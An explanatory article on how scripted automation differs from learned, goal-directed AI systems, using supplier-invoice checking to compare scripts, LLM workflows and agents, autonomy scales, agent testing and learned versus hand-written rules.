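# The boundary between scripted automation and learned, goal-directed AI systems

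## Scripts, workflows, trained models and agents

In office software, automation means that a computer does all or part of a task that a person used to do. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (Vu, Leopold and van der Aa, 2025) uses a definition of this kind, which does not specify how the computer does the task. A script, at one end of the range, is a program whose steps and branches people wrote in full before it ran. Systems at the other end are built on trained models and choose their own steps towards an outcome that someone has described. A single product may contain both. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, found that many established automation platforms have added blocks that call a language model.

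Supplier invoices are a useful example because people have tried most of these techniques on them. After a company orders and receives goods, the supplier sends an invoice, and someone in accounts payable (the department that pays suppliers) has to check whether it is correct before the company pays.

### Scripts, branches and states

The core of a script for this job can be four comparisons, which *Blockchain Based Accounts Payable Platform for Goods Trade* (2021) sets out as inequalities. With *q* for a quantity and *p* for a price per item:

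- *q*(invoiced) ≤ *q*(ordered)
- *p*(invoiced) ≤ *p*(ordered)
- *q*(invoiced) ≤ *q*(received)
- *q*(invoiced) ≤ *q*(accepted)

Accountants call a comparison of the bill with the order a two-way match. A three-way match also checks the quantity received, and a four-way match adds the quantity accepted. The buyer owes the quantity accepted times the price on the order. Suppose a company orders 100 lamps at $20 each, receives 95, accepts 90 and gets a bill for 100. The two-way match passes because the bill agrees with the order. The three-way match fails because the company was billed for 100 lamps but received only 95. The company owes 90 × $20 = $1,800, but the bill is for $2,000.

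Each comparison creates a branch, a point where the program takes one path if a condition holds and another if it does not. The Workflow Management Coalition's *Terminology & Glossary* (1999), a set of standard definitions from a non-profit industry body, calls a branch an "OR-split" and the test that selects the path a "transition condition".

A state machine lists the conditions, or states, an item can be in and the permitted moves between them. An invoice might be received, matched, awaiting approval, paid or rejected, with no permitted move from "received" straight to "paid". The program determines the next state from only the current state and the latest event, so anyone who reads the list can see every move the process allows.

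A workflow engine is software that runs such a process. It reads the process definition, opens a new instance for each invoice, moves that instance from step to step and adds tasks to people's lists when a step needs a person. The Workflow Management Coalition defined a workflow as the automation of a business process in which documents, information or tasks pass between participants under procedural rules. It loosely distinguished production workflows, where people define most of the rules in advance, from ad hoc ones, where the rules can change while the process runs. Writers on AI systems usually mean something close to a production workflow, in which the control flow (the order of the steps and whatever decides that order) is written in code, even if some steps call a trained model.

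### Robotic process automation and orchestration

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts, not physical robots, to operate office software through its screens, with the same clicks and keystrokes a clerk would use. A company can therefore automate an accounting step without rebuilding its accounting system. Some vendors also offer recorders that turn a person's on-screen actions into a bot. The person still specifies the steps, but by demonstrating them instead of typing them.

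Vu and colleagues, who analysed the websites of 18 vendors, distinguish RPA from the automation of orchestration, which is the coordination of several programs, models or people within one process. An RPA bot might copy an invoice total from an attachment into an accounting screen. Orchestration covers the steps around that, such as sending the invoice to the right manager for approval, and to a more senior one if the first doesn't reply.

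The same vendors distinguish attended bots, which start when an employee calls them, from unattended ones, which start on a schedule or when an earlier step triggers them. An unattended bot that archives every paid invoice has a good deal of autonomy, since it runs without a person acting or approving, but it has no discretion because its code leaves it no choice of next step.

### Training and policies

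A learned system gets its behaviour from parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is an automatic search for parameter values that do well by some measure. Write *f*θ(*x*) for the output that a system with parameters θ gives for input *x*. When the training data consist of *N* inputs *x*ᵢ paired with correct answers *y*ᵢ, training looks for values of θ that make the average error small:

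*L*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ error(*f*θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

A neural network is usually trained by working out how *L* would change if each parameter moved slightly, moving them all a little in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeating this many times. In a document reader, *x* is a scanned invoice and *y* is the total that a clerk typed in. Nobody has to write the rule that the total stands to the right of the word "Total". If the trained document reader behaves as though it followed that rule, it does so because that reduced the error during training.

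In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number *R*, and training adjusts θ to raise the average of *R* over many attempts. This does not require a list of correct answers. The score can come from people's judgements or from an automatic check. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a family of methods that use verifiable outcomes, such as whether a piece of code ran, as the reward.

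A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. People can write one ("if the match passes and the total is under $500, pay"), or training can produce one. Researchers usually denote a trained policy as πθ(*a* | *o*), the probability of taking action *a* after observing *o*.

### Language models, tools and the loop

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and a program builds a reply by picking one fragment after another. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions.

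Weber points out that such a model produces only text. To affect anything else, it needs tools, which are functions that a surrounding program runs for it. The prompt (the text the model receives) describes the available tools. The model then writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to use, such as a purchase-order search with the order number. The surrounding program holds the passwords and runs the search. It puts the result in the next prompt, and the model writes again.

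An LLM agent repeats this exchange in a loop. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in LangChain, a widely known programming framework. The model reads the request and either answers or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, it reads the result and repeats the process until it is ready to give a final answer. The model therefore decides which tool to call next and when to stop. Developers have competing definitions of an agent, and some usage is loose. Weber, for example, applies "AI agent" to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. In the narrower sense, an "LLM agent" must have this loop.

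### One job, five versions

Version A is a script with fixed rules. Invoices arrive as structured data. The script applies the four comparisons, pays the invoices that pass and puts the rest in a clerk's queue.

Version B keeps all those rules and adds a trained document reader in front of them, because many invoices arrive as scans and a script cannot compare a picture with a number. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) presents a reader built to supply data to RPA. It combines a language model, text patterns that tolerate small deviations, and a trained component that picks out names. Its score on the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.81 on a set of invoices and 0.99 on resumes. The branches are still the ones people wrote, but a reader with these scores will make mistakes, and a misread total can send an invoice down the wrong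 branch.

In version C, a workflow calls a language model at fixed points. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines a public template that works this way on n8n, a platform where users build workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. An employee uploads an invoice to a messaging service, the workflow converts the image to text, and a language model extracts the supplier and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the format of the model's answer, looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with a database and sends it down one of several prepared routes. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. The template only tracks payments, but adding a payment step at the end would not change the design. The model's answer influences which of the fixed routes an invoice takes.

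Version D is an LLM agent. It receives the instruction "settle these invoices correctly" and a set of tools for searching orders and contracts, writing to suppliers and issuing payments. No code determines which tool it uses first. Zhao and colleagues give a constructed example of a similar agent, which checks a $45,000 consulting invoice but only advises a clerk. The agent reads the company's written payment procedure, queries the supplier's record and the purchase order, searches for the contract, checks the budget and wrongly reports that everything is in order. The procedure sets the threshold for an extra review at $50,000, but the company has since lowered it to $25,000. The purchase order also shows the procurement department's approval as pending, which the agent overlooks because the procedure does not tell it to check. An agent like version D may still follow rules people wrote,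 but it reads them as text while it works, whereas in version A the rules are the program.

Version E is the agent from version D, trained further with a reward for settled invoices, which changes its parameters. Zhao and colleagues' own system instead improves an agent by correcting its instructions and reference documents, without changing the model.

Someone has to decide what earns the reward in version E. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build working agents, includes a task on checking supplier invoices and scores it on 60 of them with a weighted mean:

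score = 0.3 × accuracy + 0.3 × recall + 0.2 × fault type + 0.2 × quality of reason

Accuracy is the share of decisions to flag or not flag an invoice that were right. Recall is the share of faulty invoices that the checker caught. A checker that flagged all 60 invoices would have perfect recall but lower accuracy, which is one reason to count both. The benchmark uses this score to evaluate finished systems, but a developer could use a similar number as a reward. The reward in version E is cruder because it counts every invoice settled, while the instruction is to settle invoices *correctly*.

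### Four separate questions

The table gives a typical design for each version.

| Version | Who chooses the next step? | Where did the rules come from? | Is there a goal? | When must a person act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Script | Code | People wrote them | Only the designers' own purpose | When a match fails |
| B. Script with trained reader | Code | People wrote the branches; training produced the reader | Only the designers' own purpose | When a match fails or the reader finds no usable value |
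| C. Workflow with language model | Code, sometimes on the basis of the model's answer | People wrote the process and prompts; training produced the model | Each prompt states a task for one step | At the review steps in the process |
| D. LLM agent | The model, within the limits of its tools | Training produced the model; people wrote its instructions and the documents it reads | Yes, stated in words | Only where a tool demands approval |
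| E. Agent trained by reward | The model, within the limits of its tools | As in D, plus training on reward | Stated in words, with the reward as a second target | Only where a tool demands approval |

A and B differ mainly in where their rules came from. In D, unlike in C, the model chooses the next step. D and E have the same tools and the same instruction, but differ in what shaped their parameters. The entries on goals record only whether someone has stated an outcome for the system to reach. It is harder to determine whether a system is goal-directed, in the sense that its behaviour is best explained by an outcome it tends to bring about by different routes. There are several theories about this.

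The last column depends least on the others. A company could require a signature for every payment in version E, or let version A pay whatever passes and reject whatever fails with nobody watching. Existing systems vary in the same way. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which includes a vendor-invoice task in a simulated company, the agent is instructed to make reasonable assumptions rather than ask questions ("Do not ask clarifying questions"), so no person takes part between the request and the result. Of the 6,003 public n8n workflows that Tang and colleagues analysed, all of which include a language model, only 167 (2.78%) had a detectable human approval step between the model and an action on an outside service. These are published designs, and many may be demonstrations, so the figure is weak evidence about what companies run internally.

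The answer to "Is this automation or AI?" therefore depends on which of the four questions the person is asking. Version B is plain automation if the question is who chooses the next step, but partly AI if the question is where the rules came from.

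## Who chooses the next step: code, model or person

Developers who build software on language models usually classify a system by what chooses its next step. A widely cited form of this test comes from *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024 for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models. Some of Anthropic's customers used "agent" for systems that run independently for long periods, while others used it for software that follows prescribed steps. Schluntz and Zhang called all of these "agentic systems" but distinguished workflows, in which "predefined code paths" coordinate the models and tools, from agents, in which the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". By this test, version C of the invoice system is a workflow and version D is an agent.

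In a blog post also titled *Building effective agents*, Simon Willison welcomed the essay largely because it gives a definition and uses it consistently. He complained that most people who talk about agents assume everyone else means the same thing by the word.

Workflows and agents both use what Schluntz and Zhang call an augmented LLM, a language model with tools, memory and a way to look up documents. Even in a workflow, where code fixes the order of the steps, the model can write its own search queries and select a tool within a step.

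### Five workflow patterns

Schluntz and Zhang describe five common workflow patterns, which leave different amounts to the model.

In prompt chaining, each call to a model works on the output of the previous call. Code fixes the number and order of the calls and can check the output between them. The model decides only what each output contains. For a faulty invoice, one call might extract the billed items, code might check that they add up to the total, and a second call might draft a letter to the supplier. The chain takes longer than a single call, but each call tends to be more accurate because its task is easier.

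In routing, a model or an older kind of classifier assigns the input to a category, and code then runs the procedure prepared for that category. A customer-service system might separate refund requests from technical questions. The developer writes the list of routes, and the model or classifier chooses one for each message.

With parallelisation, code starts several model calls at once and combines their answers. The calls may handle different parts of a job, or they may all do the same job and vote. Suppose three calls each judge whether an invoice looks forged, and code holds the invoice if at least two answer yes. The models judge the invoice, but the developer has already set the number of calls and the threshold. Lowering the threshold to one vote would catch more forgeries but also hold more genuine invoices.

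In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model breaks a task into subtasks, hands them to other model calls (the workers) and combines the results. Code fixes the order of these three steps, but the central model decides how many subtasks there are and what each one is. For one disputed invoice, it might have one worker read the contract and another read the delivery notes. For the next, it might need only the contract.

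In the evaluator-optimiser pattern, one model call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the two alternate. Code fixes this order and can cap the number of rounds. Within any cap, the evaluating model's verdict determines whether another round follows. Schluntz and Zhang suggest the pattern for literary translation and for searches in which the evaluator judges whether to keep looking.

The orchestrator-workers pattern fits poorly with the definition of a workflow in "Building Effective Agents". "Building Effective Agents" recommends the pattern for tasks whose subtasks can't be predicted, such as a change to a program that may affect two files or twenty, with the subtasks "determined by the orchestrator based on the specific input". A model that sets its own subtasks is already directing much of its own process, though code still fixes the overall structure. In the simplest version,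 the central model plans once, whereas an agent can choose again after every result.

The five patterns are therefore better understood as points on a scale of how much control the model has. In chaining and parallelisation, the model fills in content. In routing, it picks from a list of next steps, in evaluator-optimiser it influences when the work stops, and in orchestrator-workers it writes the list of steps. LangChain described such degrees of control in its August 2025 documentation, from a model that routes between two paths to one that decides which of many tools to call.

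### Developers' definitions in 2026

Anthropic's wording had spread by 2026. LangChain's documentation of June 2026 describes workflows as having "predetermined code paths" and agents as defining their own processes and tool usage. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for companies, makes the same distinction, although the company now also uses "dynamic workflow" to mean a script that Claude writes for the task at hand.

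Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found that there is still no standard definition of an agent. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside Anthropic's. Even simple cases can fit one definition but not the other. A script that pays a company's staff every month without supervision fits OpenAI's definition because it independently accomplishes a task on the company's behalf, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because code fixes every step. A model that selects its own tools but has to ask a clerk before using any of them fits Anthropic's definition but hardly counts as independent.

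Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. They also report that confusion about agents causes practical problems. In a user study by Shome and colleagues, some participants misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the agent would do.

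### Counting the paths

What chooses the next step greatly affects testing. Suppose a script checks whether each invoice matches the order, whether the supplier is new, and whether the total is above $500. If every combination of results can occur, the script has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. A tester can make up eight invoices, one for each path, and check that each ends where it should. These tests may still miss an error at a boundary, such as an invoice for exactly $500, but they cover every path the script can take.

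An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of twenty steps can follow 10²⁰ possible sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. The count excludes what the model writes into each tool call, so a call to the payment tool counts as one option whether the amount is $20 or $20,000.

A script can also have too many paths to test. One with 67 independent yes/no branches in a row has 2⁶⁷ paths, about 1.5 × 10²⁰. Testers manage because they can read the condition each branch depends on. If the check for a new supplier uses only the supplier's number, they don't need to repeat the test for every combination of the other 66 branches. An agent's choice at step fifteen can depend on everything in its prompt, which by then may include fourteen tool calls and their results, so a good choice after one such history is only weak evidence about the choice after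 another.

The count also overstates how varied an agent's behavior will be. A trained model gives almost no probability to most of the 10²⁰ sequences the code permits; for example, it is unlikely to look up the same purchase order twenty times. Testers have to run the agent to find out what it tends to do.

Testing an agent therefore resembles a survey. Testers run it on a sample of invoices and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

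(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of *n* = 300 clean runs in a row is about 0.05. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A company that handles 10,000 invoices a month could still be making up to 100 mistakes a month. The result holds only for invoices like those in the sample, and the tester needs to repeat the test if the model is replaced or the prompt is reworded.

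Version C needs both kinds of test. Testers can put each possible model answer into the workflow by hand and check the route that follows, as they would with a script. They need sampling only to learn how often the model gives the right answer.

Developers can bring some of this certainty to version D by building limits into its tools. The payment tool's code could reject any amount above the accepted quantity times the price on the order. Testers can check that rule like any other branch, and it holds for all 10²⁰ sequences, provided the agent has no other way to pay. Schluntz and Zhang recommend guardrails of this general kind, a maximum number of rounds, and extensive tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm).

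The developers of one coding agent report that they spent more time on its tools than on the overall prompt. For example, the model made errors with relative file paths after the agent had moved to a different folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the errors stopped.

Their general advice is to use the simplest design that works. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictable results, while agents suit open-ended tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted. Agents also cost more to run, and their errors can compound.

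### The scripted loop around every agent

One can object that the distinction disappears in an agent's code, because the loop around the model is itself a script. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, published in January 2026, describes how the loop in the company's coding agent, Codex, queries the model again after every tool call and stops when a reply contains no tool calls.

A flowchart of that loop needs only one branch, which checks whether the model requested a tool. Described this way, version D is a workflow with a single repeated step, and version C looks more complicated because it has duplicate checks and prepared routes.

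*Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, distinguishes scripted from policy-driven orchestration by what controls the next action while the system runs. Both kinds of system can loop. In scripted orchestration, developers fix the routes, conditions and stopping points in advance, and the program follows one of those routes. In policy-driven orchestration, a policy (usually a language model) chooses the actions, the values passed to tools and the stopping point during the run. By this test, a team of models with assigned roles, retries and votes is still scripted if someone could list all its branches and stopping conditions beforehand.

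The computer that runs version A, an ordinary script, repeatedly fetches an instruction and carries it out. This loop is the same whether the script pays invoices or sorts photographs, so an accountant who wants to know why a payment went out has to read the script. Version D's outer loop explains just as little, and no script lists the payments to make, so the explanation has to come from the model's parameters and the text it received.

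Whether a system is an agent does not depend on randomness. A developer can set a language model always to take the most probable next fragment of text, which makes its replies more repeatable. Version D would still be an agent on that setting, because its code would not specify the order in which the tools are used.

The line between scripted automation and goal-directed AI depends on the level of description, so anyone who draws it should name the level. Code chooses the steps if they are described as "query the model" and "run the tool", but the model chooses them if they are described as "search for the contract", "write to the supplier" and "pay". The second description matters more to a company using the system, because those steps have consequences outside the program.

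Some designs are hard to classify, such as a system in which a model drafts a complete plan and a program then executes it without deviation. The Hugging Face article classes this as a workflow that AI wrote for a single task, but places it closer to agents if the system can revise the plan during execution. Orchestrator-workers systems can reasonably be classified the same way, as scripted in their execution if they follow one fixed plan and as agents if they replan repeatedly.

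In the documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, Microsoft describes a spectrum from a single agent that picks every step to a workflow that runs without any language model. Microsoft says most real applications fall in between, with a workflow that fixes the overall order and agents that handle particular steps. For each step, the developer decides whether a model, code or a person should determine what happens. In an invoice process, for example, the developer might have code do the matching, an agent handle the mismatches and a clerk make the final payment.

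Microsoft labels the ends of this spectrum "fully intelligent" and "fully deterministic", which confuses ability with control. The spectrum measures how much of the process the model controls. A workflow can use a very capable model only to sort invoices into three piles, while an agent can let a weak model choose freely among ten tools. Microsoft's developers can also wrap a workflow so that other programs call it as they would an agent, with its inner workings hidden from them.

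### Discretion and autonomy

A person can approve a step without choosing it. A system's discretion (the choices its code leaves open) can therefore differ widely from its autonomy (how far it runs without a person).

A nightly payroll script has full autonomy and no discretion, like the bot that archives paid invoices. It multiplies hours by rates and sends the payments without human involvement. An agent that needs approval for every action has full discretion and no autonomy, because it may propose any use of its tools but can't complete any action alone. Other systems have both autonomy and discretion, or neither.

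| | A person approves every action | No person takes part during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Code fixes the next step | A script that shows a clerk each transfer and waits for a click | A nightly payroll script |
| A model chooses the next step | Version D with approval required for every tool | Version D left to run overnight |

Requiring approval limits what an agent does more than what it chooses. A clerk who approves payments sees the payment that the agent proposes, but not necessarily the contract that the agent never opened. If the clerk refuses, the model produces the next proposal. The clerk can block a wrong payment, but still depends on the model to propose the right one.

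The errors differ too. If the payroll script contains a wrong rate, it will underpay the same people every month until somebody notices, and a programmer can find the line responsible. The overnight agent may settle one invoice correctly and mishandle a similar one because of a phrase in a supplier's letter, and a programmer would have no single line to correct.

### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers were grading how people and computers divided work long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. They proposed ten levels for sharing a decision between the operator and a computer, since an operator could control the arm directly or hand part of the job to the computer. The table paraphrases the version that later writers usually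 quote and applies it to the disputed lamp bill, where the company owed $1,800 and the supplier had asked for $2,000.

| Level | What the computer does | With the disputed invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The clerk works it out and pays |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists paying in full, paying part, querying and rejecting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows paying part and querying |
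| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends paying $1,800 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Pays $1,800 after a click |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays at 5 p.m. unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Pays and answers queries about it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | Pays and reports only what it classes as unusual |
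| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Pays; the clerk has no say |

The levels form a single scale, but what separates one level from the next varies. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. At level 5 the payment goes through only if the person approves it, while at level 6 it goes through unless the person objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person learns afterwards. The scale also barely measures how much discretion the system has. A payroll script that sends a summary after each run is at level 7, and so is an agent that chooses freely among ten tools and then sends a summary.

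Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later refined the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

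Two companies can each automate half of their invoice process in very different ways. In the first, software reads the invoices and compares them with the orders, and a clerk decides whether to pay and sends the money. In the second, a clerk reads the invoices and decides, and software sends the money. The first company's software can misread a total and give the clerk a wrong figure that looks reliable. The second company doesn't have that problem, but its software will carry out a clerk's mistake immediately.

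The four stages also show where the advisory agent in Zhao and colleagues' consulting-invoice example went wrong. The agent had no power to pay, so it scores nothing on the last stage. Its errors came earlier, when it relied on an outdated review threshold and overlooked a pending approval. A company that asked only who authorises payments would conclude that a person was fully in charge, even though that person was working from the agent's faulty analysis.

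Neither scheme separates scripts from learned systems. Parasuraman and colleagues' stages describe how much of each function a computer performs, which can be the same for a hand-written comparison and a trained model.

### Five roles for the user

Scales for language-model agents build on this older work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's remaining role. To show that the level is a design choice, it keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

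- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when the user asks.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent share the planning and the work. The user can edit the agent's plan and take over any of its tasks.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the research, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
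- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or a sign-off on an important action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The third and fourth levels are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. Feng and colleagues separate them by the kind of question. A level 3 agent may ask what the user most wants from a report before writing it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

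That example also shows that the scale measures more than how little a person is involved. As the level rises, the agent takes over planning as well as execution, so its discretion usually grows with its autonomy. Version D is hard to place on the scale when every tool requires approval. Its user only approves, which suggests level 4, but the agent may interrupt that user more often than a level 3 agent would.

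Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs, and from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions, and a weak one can run at level 5 on a simple task. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it can do so little, but it has high autonomy if it processes many sums in the background without supervision.

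Companies can use such a scale to decide how closely to control their agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internally built agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the level alone is a rough guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that earns money entirely by itself may be about as risky as one that needs a single click from its user.

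"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reached the required score would be at level 5, the highest. If it fell short, a user would give approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reached the score.

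This test finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends on the agent's ability and the difficulty of the tasks, so it doesn't quite measure what the definition describes. An error-prone invoice agent built to run without anyone would fail the unaided round and receive a lower level, even though it would keep paying invoices alone in daily use. Evaluators could catch such cases by also recording how often the agent stops and waits for a person during normal use.

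### Conflicting senses of "agency" and "autonomy"

Other researchers use "agency" and "autonomy" differently. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to act and carry out plans towards a given goal, and autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and formulate the goals. The paper applies these terms to Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents. Workflows have "high agency" because they carry out a developer's plan, and agents have "high autonomy" because they form their own plan.

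Suppose version C runs all night without a clerk and has only a few narrow tools. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, it has high autonomy because nobody takes part, and low agency because it can do little. Hassan and colleagues' definitions reverse both ratings, because the system carries out a plan that people wrote.

Hassan and colleagues also use "autonomy" in two senses, tying it first to formulating *goals* and later to formulating *the plan*. Version D receives its goal from the company and makes its own plan, so it is autonomous only in the second sense. The same ambiguity appears when they call products such as Codex and Claude Code "autonomous coding agents". On their scale from 0 to 5, the target for these products is level 3 ("goal-agentic"), but autonomy in the scale's sense begins at level 4. A level 4 system would receive a broad instruction such as "ensure the reliability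 of the payment service" and work out for itself which technical goals to pursue.

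## Rules written by people and rules learned from data

Version B of the invoice system combines branches that people wrote with a trained document reader. A smaller example shows how each kind of rule is made.

A clerk worried about large bills writes the rule "flag invoices above $5,000". The rule applies to every later invoice, including totals she has never seen. She chose the number, perhaps because her manager must sign for anything larger, and she can explain or change it.

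A learning program starts from past decisions instead. Suppose clerks passed invoices for $4,100, $4,600 and $5,200 and flagged invoices for $6,300 and $7,000, and the program looks for a rule of the form "flag if the total is above *t*". A threshold fits all five decisions whenever

5,200 ≤ *t* < 6,300

With *t* = 5,500 the rule flags a bill for $5,800, and with *t* = 6,000 it passes the same bill. Both thresholds fit every example. Many programs would use the midpoint, $5,750, but that choice comes from the program's design, not from anything the clerks did. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several rules that disagree about new cases.

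The clerk's own threshold of $5,000 doesn't fit the data, because somebody approved a bill for $5,200. That may have been a mistake or a sensible exception for a trusted supplier. The program can't distinguish between the two, so it treats the decision as correct.

More examples would narrow the range for *t*, but they help less if the program can use other facts about an invoice. Suppose both flagged invoices came from new suppliers and the other three came from old ones. "Flag new suppliers" then fits the examples as well as a threshold does. The two rules give different results for a $9,000 bill from an old supplier, but a thousand more examples won't show which rule is right if all the large bills come from new suppliers and all the small ones from old suppliers.

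### Underdetermination in large networks

A network with billions of parameters can combine facts in far more ways than a single threshold can. Two networks with different parameters can still give the same output for every input, in which case the difference is harmless. Problems arise when networks agree on the available examples but disagree on other inputs.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind that the developers kept back from training. They trained models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the random starting values of the parameters. Models with nearly the same held-out score got different results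 on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-out test doesn't measure. This happened in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

One stress test for an invoice reader could compare its accuracy across suppliers' countries, and another could use blurred scans. A third could change only the logo on an invoice and check that the reader still finds the same total. Two readers might both score 99% on ordinary invoices while only one passes the logo test.

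D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors already suspected. The ink predicted the diagnosis in those images, so any network trained on them to predict as well as possible would use it. With underspecification, a sound rule may fit the data just as well as a bad one, but nothing in the training procedure favors the sound rule.

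### Learned, random, adaptive and goal-directed

A learned rule can be deterministic, though people often use "learned" as if it implied randomness, among other properties. A trained threshold of $5,750 gives the same answer every time for the same amount. Scripts can also use randomness, for example to pick one invoice in fifty for an audit. Randomness during training affects which model is produced but need not affect how that model runs.

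A learned system doesn't have to keep learning. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release and change them only when they issue a new version. A product built on a frozen model can still seem to adapt, because the surrounding program stores notes about a user and adds them to later prompts. A script can adapt in this sense too, by following a rule that a person wrote. For example, a script might block a supplier after three failed matches and therefore treat the supplier's fourth invoice differently.

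A learned system doesn't need a goal. A learned spam filter scores each message, and if the score misses a piece of spam, the filter doesn't look for another way to keep it out of the inbox. But a chess program can search for moves that lead towards a win even if all its rules are hand-written.

### Conclusions that nobody wrote

Expert systems, which were prominent in AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, apply many if-then rules taken from specialists. They show how far written rules can go beyond what the people who wrote them had in mind. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, kept its medical rules separate from the program that applied them. It worked backwards from possible conclusions. To test whether a certain organism was the cause, it looked for rules that would support that conclusion, checked their conditions, and asked the doctor for any missing facts.

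*Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), gives a sense of the range of possible results. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and would rarely find enough evidence to recommend treatment for more than about six at once. The number of ways to choose six organisms from 120 is

120! / (6! × 114!) ≈ 3.7 billion

Most of these combinations make no medical sense, as the chapter points out, but there were still far too many plausible ones to write down. MYCIN could therefore reach a conclusion that none of its developers had considered. It was still a written system, because people wrote the rules behind each conclusion and could trace how the program reached it.

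### Two ways to judge a chess position

A chess program has to judge positions that it can't play out to the end. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, a leading program, did this at the time. Experts had listed features of a position *s*, such as the value of the pieces, pawn structure and the safety of the king. The program multiplied each feature φᵢ(*s*) by a weight *w*ᵢ and added the results:

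*v*(*s*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ φᵢ(*s*)

Even this "handcrafted" evaluation was partly fitted, because its developers tuned the weights both manually and automatically. People decided that king safety should count and used a computer to help set its weight. The clerk could similarly write "flag invoices above *t*" and use a program to set *t*.

DeepMind's AlphaZero began without any list of features. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the result, *v*. AlphaZero started with random parameters and played against itself. Before each move, a search tried out continuations and produced improved move probabilities, **π**. After each game, with the result *z* scored as −1, 0 or +1, training adjusted the parameters θ to reduce

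(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the result poorly. The second is large when it gave low probability to the moves the search ranked highly, and the third discourages very large parameters. People wrote this formula, the search and the rules of chess, but the network learned to judge positions through training.

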